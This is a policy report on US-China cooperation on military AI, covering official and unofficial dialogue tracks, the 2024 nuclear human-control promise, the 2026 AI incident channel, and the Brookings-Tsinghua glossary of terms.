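# US-China cooperation on military AI: dialogue, shared rules and joint research

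## The forms that cooperation can take

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both are building it into their armed forces. They are also rivals whose forces operate close to each other in the western Pacific, so they cooperate on military AI much less than allies do. Their cooperation consists mostly of talks about how the technology might fail, a few shared promises, and unofficial meetings of scholars and retired officers. The two governments have announced no joint research on military AI, but their civilian scientists publish many AI papers together, and some of that work has military uses.

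### What militaries use AI for, and why rivals worry about its failures

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2025), lists command and control, intelligence, autonomy, logistics and training among the military tasks that AI now supports. AI software sorts satellite images and intercepted messages, suggests courses of action to commanders, steers drones and missiles, and looks for weaknesses in computer networks. *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (Wang, 2026) reports that US forces used AI more extensively in the 2026 war with Iran than in any previous war. One of their tools was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gathers data from many sources and recommends operations.

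The damage a failure does depends partly on the level at which it happens. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, separates three levels. On the battlefield, AI speeds up intelligence and strikes, and the effects stay fairly local, though they can spread. Across a theatre of operations, systems that merge data from several military services can escalate a small clash faster than commanders can follow. At the strategic level, better surveillance might let one side find the other's nuclear forces, which would give the weaker side a reason to fire early in a crisis.

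An AI error nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship during the Iran war, according to a CNN account summarised in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). An analyst at US Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other when it circulated. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials rechecked the underlying intelligence and found the mistake. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command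 did not respond to reporters, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026).

If the boarding had gone ahead, officials in Beijing would have had no way of knowing that a chatbot's error had led to it. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, makes the general point that when an autonomous system opens fire, the other side cannot tell whether a political leader ordered it or the machine did something its commanders never wanted. It adds that if each military fears the other will field a system first, both may cut their tests short and end up with less reliable weapons.

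That gives the two countries a common interest, though a limited one. Qi points out that each hopes AI will shift the balance in its own favour, not merely preserve the status quo. Qi doubts that recognising a common risk is enough to overcome the suspicion between them.

### Tracks 1, 1.5 and 2

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 is official dialogue, in which participants speak for their governments, as in the annual US-China working group on military crisis communications. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's principal director for China, Cynthia Carras, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, at the group's meeting in Washington on November 2-3, 2026. Each side then published its own account of the meeting, known as a readout. The American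 readout refers to practical ways to communicate and the Chinese one, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), refers to avoiding miscalculation, but neither mentions AI.

Track 2 talks bring together scholars, retired officers and former officials, who cannot commit their governments. Track 1.5 adds serving officials who attend in a private capacity. The Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, traces Track 2 to the tensest years of the Cold War, and the American diplomat Joseph Montville named it in 1981. The boundaries are blurry because a nominally private participant, such as a professor, may arrive with something close to instructions from a ministry.

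People can speak more freely in unofficial talks. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) notes that officials in a Track 1.5 meeting can try out an idea without making it policy, and can keep talking after official negotiations break down. Track 2 participants usually know their governments' positions but don't have to defend them. An American official asked about the Chinese ship in a Track 1 meeting would probably give a guarded answer, since it would go on the record. Retired officers at a Track 2 meeting could spend a day working through a fictional version hour by hour. But their conclusions have little effect until someone conveys them to officials through briefings and memos, or later takes a government job. CNAS similarly notes that these talks carry little risk because they commit no state to act, but that this also limits what they can achieve.

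### Seven forms of cooperation

The table lists the forms roughly in order of how much technical knowledge passes between the sides. The first four differ little, but cooperation on testing practice shares substantially more.

| Form | What the sides exchange | Who must approve | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official dialogue | Concerns, questions, statements of policy | Foreign or defence ministries | Two readouts, and officials who know each other |
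| Incident channel | Brief facts about one accident or misuse | National leaders, then the agencies that staff the line | A working line and a message format |
| Shared terminology | Definitions, and the differences between them | Nobody, if scholars write it; ministries, if it is official | A glossary |
| Norm | A promise about conduct | Leaders, or ministers acting for them | A public text that others can quote back |
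| Exchange of testing practice | Ways of finding faults, without the systems themselves | Whoever owns the methods; defence ministries for weapons | Test procedures that both sides understand |
| Parallel research | A common question beforehand, results afterwards | Each side's funders, and whoever clears results for release | Two sets of findings and a comparison |
| Joint research | Methods, data, code or equipment | Universities or companies, within the law; governments for state laboratories | Papers, code and people with new skills |

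**Official dialogue** about the ship would take place after the event. Chinese officials could ask how the false report spread, and American officials could describe what they had changed since.

An **incident channel** is for use during an incident, while the aircraft are still in the air. After their September 2026 summit, the two governments said they would set one up for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Qi proposes using such a channel narrowly, to establish whether an anomaly is real, whether it is spreading and whether someone faked it, and leaving blame for later. A message would give the time window, the sector affected, how confident the sender is about who was responsible, any signs of spoofing, and the steps taken to contain the problem. In the ship's case, an American duty officer could have warned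 that forces were approaching because of a report that was now in doubt. The warning would not have revealed how the chatbot works or what signals the Americans had intercepted.

**Shared terminology** would help the two governments classify incidents the same way. If officers gave orders based on an AI system's wrong answer, one government might record an AI failure and the other bad intelligence. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) suggests a common definition of "AI incident" as one step, because reporting systems in two countries are compatible only if they count the same things. Scholars can define terms without waiting for ministries, as the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University did in their glossary. CNAS warns that states' failure to agree on basic definitions hindered their efforts to write rules for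 cybersecurity.

A **norm** is a stated rule of conduct that is not legally binding, such as the two presidents' 2024 promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise does not apply to the ship, because no one was about to launch a nuclear weapon. A norm that covered the ship would require a person to check the original evidence before forces act on an identification made by AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a similar existing US procedure called target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a strike.

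In an **exchange of testing practice**, each side explains how it looks for faults in its systems. Testers could feed a system manifests for cargoes whose contents they already know, count the false alarms, and see what it does when a public record contradicts an intercept. They could describe this procedure to a rival without handing over the model or the intercepts. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Washington expected to trade "best practices" of this kind with Beijing, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, but he was speaking of advanced models in general. For military systems, Qi raises the idea only as a limited possibility for the future.

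In **parallel research**, the two countries work on the same question separately and compare results. Laboratories on each side might use their own pictures to measure how often image-recognition software mistakes a fishing boat for a warship in fog, then exchange error rates. In **joint research**, people from both countries produce one technical result together. They would train a single ship classifier on a single set of images, and everyone on the team would learn how to build it and probably how to fool it. Bucknall and colleagues similarly distinguish coordination, in which the parties pursue common goals independently, from collaboration, in which they do the work jointly.

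Several of these forms also go by the name of **confidence-building measure**: a step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its weapons. CNAS, following the scholar Marie-France Desjardins, groups such measures into four kinds:

- information-sharing and communication
- inspections and observers
- "rules of the road" for military operations
- limits on readiness and operations

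Arms control is different because it requires states to give up certain weapons or certain uses of them. The model cases come from the Cold War. Washington and Moscow agreed on a leaders' hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and in 1972 on rules for how their warships should behave near each other. People apply the label loosely to AI. *Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, uses it for declarations of principle and incident notices, but also for joint verification, meaning shared ways to check that the other side is keeping a promise. Building a verification system together could transfer a good deal of technical knowledge, while a declaration transfers almost none.

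### Knowledge and commitment do not rise together

The forms of cooperation in the table rank differently by the political commitment they require than by the knowledge they transfer. Moving from talk towards joint research therefore does not require more of the two governments at every step.

Neither side learned anything about the other's technology from the 2024 nuclear promise, but it took two presidents to make it, and either country would lose credibility by openly breaking it. A co-authored paper on recognising ships, by contrast, gives a working method to the other country and anyone else who reads it, but commits neither government to anything. The researchers may never speak to a diplomat. Bucknall and colleagues list what academics typically have to do: assess whether someone could misuse the results, look into a partner's military links, and check names against sanctions lists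 and technologies against export controls. These requirements are part of research security, the laws and rules meant to stop a rival from gaining military advantage through scientific collaboration. They can block a project, but meeting them is very different from negotiating a treaty.

This partly explains why cooperation on AI between the American and Chinese governments has been far more limited than collaboration between the two countries' researchers. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers in the United States and China collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other pair of countries. On AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American authors, though most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

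How much a form of cooperation commits the two countries depends largely on who takes part, and how much knowledge it transfers depends largely on what they share, so the same form can rank very differently on these two scales. A glossary written by two universities binds nobody, but it would if it were attached to a leaders' statement. Joint research between defence ministries would rank high on both scales. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, when scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Countries can also share knowledge without a joint project. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides stood to gain from fewer accidents, and the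 early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

### Military AI and civilian AI with security effects

Almost all the joint research just described is civilian. Military AI, in the narrow sense, means systems that armed forces build, buy or use for their own tasks. A much larger body of civilian AI can also affect security. Schuler gives the example of an Iran-linked actor that used Claude, a general-purpose model from the American company Anthropic, to collect information on US naval forces and build targeting material. Governments also disagree on what counts as military. UNIDIR finds that some count disaster relief as a military function, while others include only battlefield uses.

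Civilian AI research can easily be put to military use. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's research institute in China, introduced deep residual networks, which Bucknall and colleagues credit with greatly advancing deep learning. The team built them to recognise everyday objects in photographs, but militaries can train the same design to recognise ships.

Official talks have the opposite problem because they are split between separate channels. The AI dialogue that Bessent described covers advanced models before their release, which is mostly a matter for companies, while the military working group covers crises between the two armed forces. An incident in which a chatbot misleads a military analyst would fall partly under both. At the September summit, the governments agreed to the AI incident channel and a memorandum on military crisis communications, but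 China's one-page statement gave few details, and it is unclear which channel an officer should use the next time a ship is misidentified.

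## What the two governments have agreed

The September 2026 statements came almost three years after the American and Chinese presidents first agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Since then the two sides have held one stand-alone meeting on AI, published one matching promise about nuclear weapons, and announced a dialogue and an incident channel without describing how either will work. In November 2026 an American official reported a second promise, about military operations in general, but China has published nothing confirming it.

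### The first talks, 2023-2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on November 15, 2023, and agreed that officials would discuss the risks of advanced AI. They separately agreed to restart the military contacts that China had cut off in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. AI talks and military talks have been separate since this meeting. Press reports before the summit had predicted a joint pledge to keep AI out of drones and nuclear command, but neither government announced one.

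US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, the White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the science ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the industry ministry. The article lists no defence ministry on either side, so the talks were unlikely to go far into weapons.

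Each government published its own readout. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and raised the misuse of AI, including by China. They also said that keeping lines of communication open was part of managing competition responsibly. The Chinese called the discussion "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector, such as export controls on chips. They also wanted the United Nations to take the central role in governing AI. The Americans did not endorse that and spoke more loosely of building a "global consensus".

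The delegations left Geneva without a joint statement, a shared project or new rules, so officials on both sides had no follow-up work to do. Geopolitechs nevertheless judged the tone fairly positive and saw the meeting as groundwork for later talks. China treated the talks as a way to support the wider relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. China's main grievance was chips, which Washington did not intend to negotiate there. The governments later agreed in principle to a second round, but Biden left office before it took place.

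### The promise on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi made a firmer statement at their last meeting as presidents, on November 16, 2024, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. Both governments' readouts recorded that the two leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both mentioned developing military AI prudently and responsibly. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries had formally stated, at leaders' level, that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

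China's agreement was new, but the commitment was already US policy. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

The promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control exists only as parallel sentences in the two governments' readouts. Neither government defined "control" or proposed a way to check on the other. The promise does not cover AI that might feed into the decision, such as early-warning software that identifies a missile launch or a planning tool that ranks a president's options. If a president ordered a strike because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles, a human would still have made the decision and the country would arguably have kept its word.

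The line about prudent development is broader, covering all military AI, but much weaker, because almost any military could call its own programme prudent.

### The gap of 2025 and the Beijing summit

The AI talks did not resume when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Geopolitechs reports that many people expected the new administration to revive them, but it showed little enthusiasm, and negotiations centred on chip exports and access to computing power. Trump and Xi did not meet until October 30, 2025, in Busan, South Korea. They planned a state visit to Beijing for the first week of April 2026, but the Iran war delayed it until May, according to the encyclopedia article *2026 state visit by Donald Trump to China*.

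The two governments gave different accounts of what the Beijing summit had achieved on AI. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), dated May 17, lists aircraft orders, beef and poultry sales, rare earths and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI.

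American confirmation came only in television interviews, which Geopolitechs collected. Trump told Fox News that the leaders had talked about guardrails, but said these were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors. That aim concerns criminals and terrorists, and has little to do with how the two armed forces treat each other. DigiChina's forum of specialists in US-China science and technology, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

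### New York and Washington, September 2026

On September 20, four days before Xi was due at the White House, Bessent proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trade officials handled the negotiations, with Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", and presented the idea as a line of communication rather than a treaty.

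Greer said the talks did not cover controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, although Beijing had pressed for years to reopen the issue. Earlier in the month, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported that the Americans also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. According to Stanciuc, the Chinese readout did not address the American proposal.

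Xi and Trump discussed AI on September 24. According to *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (李 and 颜, 2026), Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the talks, Xi wanted the two countries to continue their AI dialogue, work together to prevent misuse and keep the technology under human control. He also said they should each develop their own strengths instead of guarding against each other. In the same account, Trump replied that AI mattered to the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it and cooperate more.

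Each government then published its own list of results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on September 25, Washington time, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) on September 26. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, quotes the AI passages from the White House text and from the version on the Chinese State Council's website.

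| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

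The passages are so alike that the negotiators probably worked from a common draft. Both refer to a "next" exchange even though the governments had only just established the dialogue, which suggests that they counted the New York talks as the first. The passages differ slightly on the date, and only the American wording would have allowed a session in October.

Trump had complained in public about the term "artificial intelligence" and proposed "super intelligence" as a replacement. According to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026; CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese text does not use it. In September, Xinhua used the ordinary Chinese word for AI when reporting Trump's remarks. In November, it switched to a literal translation of "super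 intelligence" for his remarks but kept the ordinary word for Xi's remarks at the same meeting.

The White House uses "SI" (superintelligence) for AI of every kind, so the choice of term is so far a matter of style. The term could cause trouble later because AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass human ability. An official who takes over the channel in a few years might read "SI incident" in the researchers' sense and decide that an incident involving an ordinary targeting program does not qualify.

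Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) also reported that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. It listed the memorandum separately, after the eight outcomes, and did not connect it with the AI channel. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the emphasis on working-level and military contacts looked like an effort to make the stability between the leaders more durable.

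### The terms of the incident channel

Each government has published one sentence on the terms of the channel, which is bilateral and for incidents involving AI. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear what kinds of incident would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would tell the other.

The American proposal in New York set the threshold at national security events. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on November 10, Bessent referred to a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. Foreign Minister Wang Yi emphasized misuse, saying the leaders had agreed to make good use of AI dialogue mechanisms and to prevent misuse and abuse jointly, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S.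 relationship* (2026). Neither government has said which agency will answer a call, whether a call is obligatory, or whether the channel covers accidents involving military systems.

These statements fit some incidents much better than others. If a criminal group used AI agents to attack hospitals or banks in both countries, either government could report it without admitting a fault of its own, and both have said they want to prevent misuse. It would be harder to report a naval drone that strayed towards a rival's ship because its software failed. Its owner would have to disclose a weakness in its own weapons, over a communication line that trade officials negotiated and that no public text extends to the armed forces.

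Trump also qualified his commitment when he agreed to the alert system in September, saying he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Beijing was warmer about the talks in public, calling them an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

### What happened in Shenzhen

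In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He did not announce a military promise.

Trump and Xi met on November 19, on the margins of that year's APEC summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in different ways. He first referred to "any military decisions", then said the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and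 later said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved. He also said competition over AI would not affect the agreement.

China's readout does not confirm this. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It does not mention military uses, and it presents the remark as Xi's own view, not as something the two leaders agreed. The longer Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), is no more specific. Both versions do record an agreement to draw up an action plan for a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", the phrase the two governments had used since May.

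China has not denied Bessent's account. Xi may have agreed to it in the room and preferred not to publish it, or he may have made only the general remark, which Bessent then described in more definite terms. One reason not to dismiss the claim is that in May China announced an AI agreement that was missing from the US fact sheet, and the September texts confirmed it. Still, a promise that one cabinet member described on television is much weaker evidence than matching readouts. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later, neither side had explained how the promise would work.

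The two governments have published no joint text of the promise. In Shenzhen they endorsed one document, a "Declaration toward Peace" with Russia. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) summarises the three leaders' agreement under four subjects, none of which is AI: UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and the futility of nuclear war. The declaration also commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, where officials could in principle discuss AI in nuclear command. But *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, 2026) noted that it has no timetable, and Vladimir Putin said the statement set no ambitious goals.

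It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November, as both governments had announced. On November 24, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, still described the next session as scheduled for that month. No public report of a separate session had appeared by early December. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step, but points out that an incident channel is useful only after something goes wrong. He wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

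### How far the two promises reach

The Shenzhen promise covers a wider range of decisions than the nuclear one, but its requirements for the humans who make them are looser.

| | Nuclear promise, 2024 | Shenzhen promise, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for it | Matching sentences in both readouts | Bessent's interview |
| Decisions covered | The use of nuclear weapons | All military decisions that involve AI, or only major operations |
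| Role of the human | Control over the decision | Involvement in it |

Bessent's wordings would have very different effects. If the promise covered any military decision, it would raise questions about ship defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles because a crew could not react in time. Both navies have such systems, and neither has offered to give them up. If the promise covered only the launch of a major operation, it would change very little, because generals and presidents already order those. Drones could still choose their own targets once a person had ordered the campaign.

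"Involved" is also weaker than "control". People were involved at every stage when the Americans nearly boarded the Chinese ship during the Iran war, so boarding it would have satisfied Bessent's broadest wording, even though they would have acted on a machine's mistake. Neither government has said what the person involved must check.

### Texts written with other countries

The United States and China have also taken positions on military AI in forums with other countries. The best known are the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. None of the texts below is legally binding.

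| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons, Geneva, 2019 | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus |
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | Wrote and endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN General Assembly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Voted for | Abstained |
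| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The two countries have accepted the same texts when the wording was general. Under the 2019 principles, which the parties to a UN weapons convention adopted by consensus, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The Call to Action asks governments to use military AI responsibly, without defining what that requires.

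China stayed out as the texts became more specific. The American-led Political Declaration asks states to test their systems for as long as they are in use, to be able to switch off those that behave in unintended ways, and to train personnel not to trust a machine's output too readily. That last measure applies directly to the case of the Chinese ship. China prefers such rules to be written at the UN, a position it also took in Geneva.

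The Seoul blueprint went further than the nuclear promise. It called for human control over all actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear weapons, which would plausibly include early-warning software. China declined to endorse the blueprint in September 2024, but two months later in Lima it accepted a narrower sentence on human control over the nuclear decision itself. China may have objected to the forum or to other parts of the blueprint, so the sequence does not prove that early warning was the obstacle.

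By 2026 the United States had pulled back as well. At A Coruña, in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, but the United States and China did not. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI in general on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). For now, the Trump administration seems willing to discuss limits in talks with China alone that it will not accept in a larger group.

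### Joint research in the official record

None of the AI commitments that the two governments have announced since 2023 provides for joint research, military or civilian. The September texts provide for exchanging views and communicating. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods comes closest to joint research, but each side would still test its own models. The request that laboratories share information about threats, which Nikkei reported before the New York talks, would not have required them to work on anything together either.

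In the Chinese version of the Shenzhen readout, by 杨 and 王, Trump says the two countries should strengthen cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence. The line could refer to research, trade or nothing in particular, and Xinhua left it out of its English version.

The governments renewed a general agreement on science and technology in December 2024. They limited it to basic research, and the State Department said it would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, a category in which Washington includes AI. Their armed forces also carry out one joint task, the search for the remains of American soldiers in China. Xinhua listed this task beside the planned crisis memorandum in September.

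## Unofficial talks and shared definitions

The two governments have not defined the key terms in their promises, including "human control" and "AI incident". Scholars, retired officers and former officials from both countries have spent years working on definitions of such terms. Much of their published work comes from one dialogue, run by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

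### How the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue works

The idea came up in July 2019 at the World Peace Forum, a conference that Tsinghua hosts. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a public discussion among members of both teams, CISS deputy director Xiao Qian recalled that Brookings had approached the centre's chair, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The first round followed in October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue on the American side, said that people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race while their governments hardly communicated about the technology. Meserole also had in mind the nuclear precedent, in which norms against proliferation began between two superpowers and then spread.

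Private donors pay for the meetings. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest. Neither government can therefore end the talks by cutting a budget, although Beijing could presumably keep its scholars at home. The teams had held nine rounds by February 2024 (Tsinghua CISS interim report, 2024) and 14 by June 2026 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, 2026). They meet in third countries, and met by video during the pandemic. Xiao said new sanctions sometimes made meetings harder to arrange.

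Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, has led the American team in recent years. Although the talks are unofficial, the Chinese side has ties to the armed forces. Fourteen people wrote the Chinese half of the glossary, including two retired PLA senior colonels and two professors at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Another was Qi Haotian, the Peking University scholar who proposed a narrow incident channel. The American half credits its experts only as a group.

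In the early rounds, each side wrote memos on agreed topics and circulated them before the meeting. Meserole thought the most useful ones were about failure modes, the ways AI systems go wrong. If American planners believe that Chinese engineers don't know how easily a ship classifier fails in fog, they may expect China to field one and rush an American one into service. A Chinese memo that describes the problem accurately weakens the argument for rushing, though it can't show that Chinese commanders listen to their engineers.

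The delegations also play through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, started with short hypothetical cases and later built full games in which Americans and Chinese sat on the same team. The cases covered accidents with AI-enabled conventional weapons, disinformation, and AI in nuclear crises. Schneider wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, so players didn't have to defend their own side. The delegations took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed what each side feared most.

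For the first few years the participants published nothing, which Meserole credits with building trust. Since 2024 they have released the glossary, separate progress reports and policy papers. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* introduces a set of papers by members of both delegations. The agenda has also shifted. Xiao listed target identification, compliance with international law and training data among the earlier subjects, while a March 2026 report in Chinese from Tsinghua CISS describes a session in Munich that February on terrorists and criminals misusing AI.

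The dialogue's results reach officials through personal contacts and commissioned work. Kahl and other former American officials can call the people who now hold their old jobs. According to its own profile, Tsinghua CISS does research for the Chinese foreign, science and finance ministries. Neither route leaves much of a public record, so the dialogue's influence is hard to measure.

### Two lists instead of one

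The delegations began work on a glossary because they kept using the same words for different things. In 2022 the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include the United States and China, had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms after ten years of difficult discussions. Xiao said this precedent persuaded the group that agreement on sensitive words was possible.

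The experts took a quicker route with the AI glossary, writing two parallel lists without trying to merge them. Speakers have still called it "common" or "shared". Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) have nearly the same headings in the same order, from weapons to the relationship between humans and machines, but each team wrote its own definitions. The Americans borrowed from Pentagon directives and dictionaries where they could. The Chinese used a PLA dictionary of military terms, national technical standards and a paper that China submitted to UN weapons talks in 2022. The American experts state that none of their definitions is official and that government policy will override them.

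Some headings could not be translated directly into Chinese. The Chinese authors report that "chain of command" has no exact equivalent and that the nearest Chinese term is "command relationship". In American doctrine, a "decision point" is a moment when a commander expects to face a key choice. The Chinese authors replace this heading with an entry on how a commander reaches a decision.

The first edition appeared on August 30, 2024. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 more terms about risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Americans added nine terms to their list that March. In January 2026 both sides added one more, "loss of control".

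Printing two lists let the teams publish without either one conceding. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the terminology group in 2023, said the aim was "understanding why we define things differently", according to China Daily. Other unofficial talks work towards a single text. A parallel dialogue on the digital economy ended its eighth round with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025), which sets out joint recommendations to both governments. A joint text is easier for officials to use than the glossary, which has no comparison of its two lists, so readers have to work out the differences themselves.

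### Three entries and the mistakes they could prevent

The entries below are condensed from the two lists.

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | A weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can override it | Two classes. "Unacceptable" weapons are lethal, have no human intervention during the whole mission, cannot be stopped once activated, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways humans cannot predict. "Acceptable" ones stay under human control and let a person intervene at any time |
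| Meaningful human control | Operators decide consciously, know enough to ensure that the attack is lawful, and have proper training and a tested weapon | A person confirms at critical points, such as verifying the target and just before the strike |
| Loss of control | Humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system | The system does not operate as humans intended, or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

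**Autonomous weapon.** A drone that picks out and attacks a warship by itself, but has an abort switch, is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. Under the Chinese one, it does not belong to the unacceptable class, because a person can still stop it. If Chinese diplomats proposed a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons, an American who knew only the Pentagon's definition might think Beijing was offering to give up such drones. But the ban would cover almost nothing that a navy would want, because the Chinese text reads as though a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, and few commanders would ask for one that kills indiscriminately and can't be switched off.

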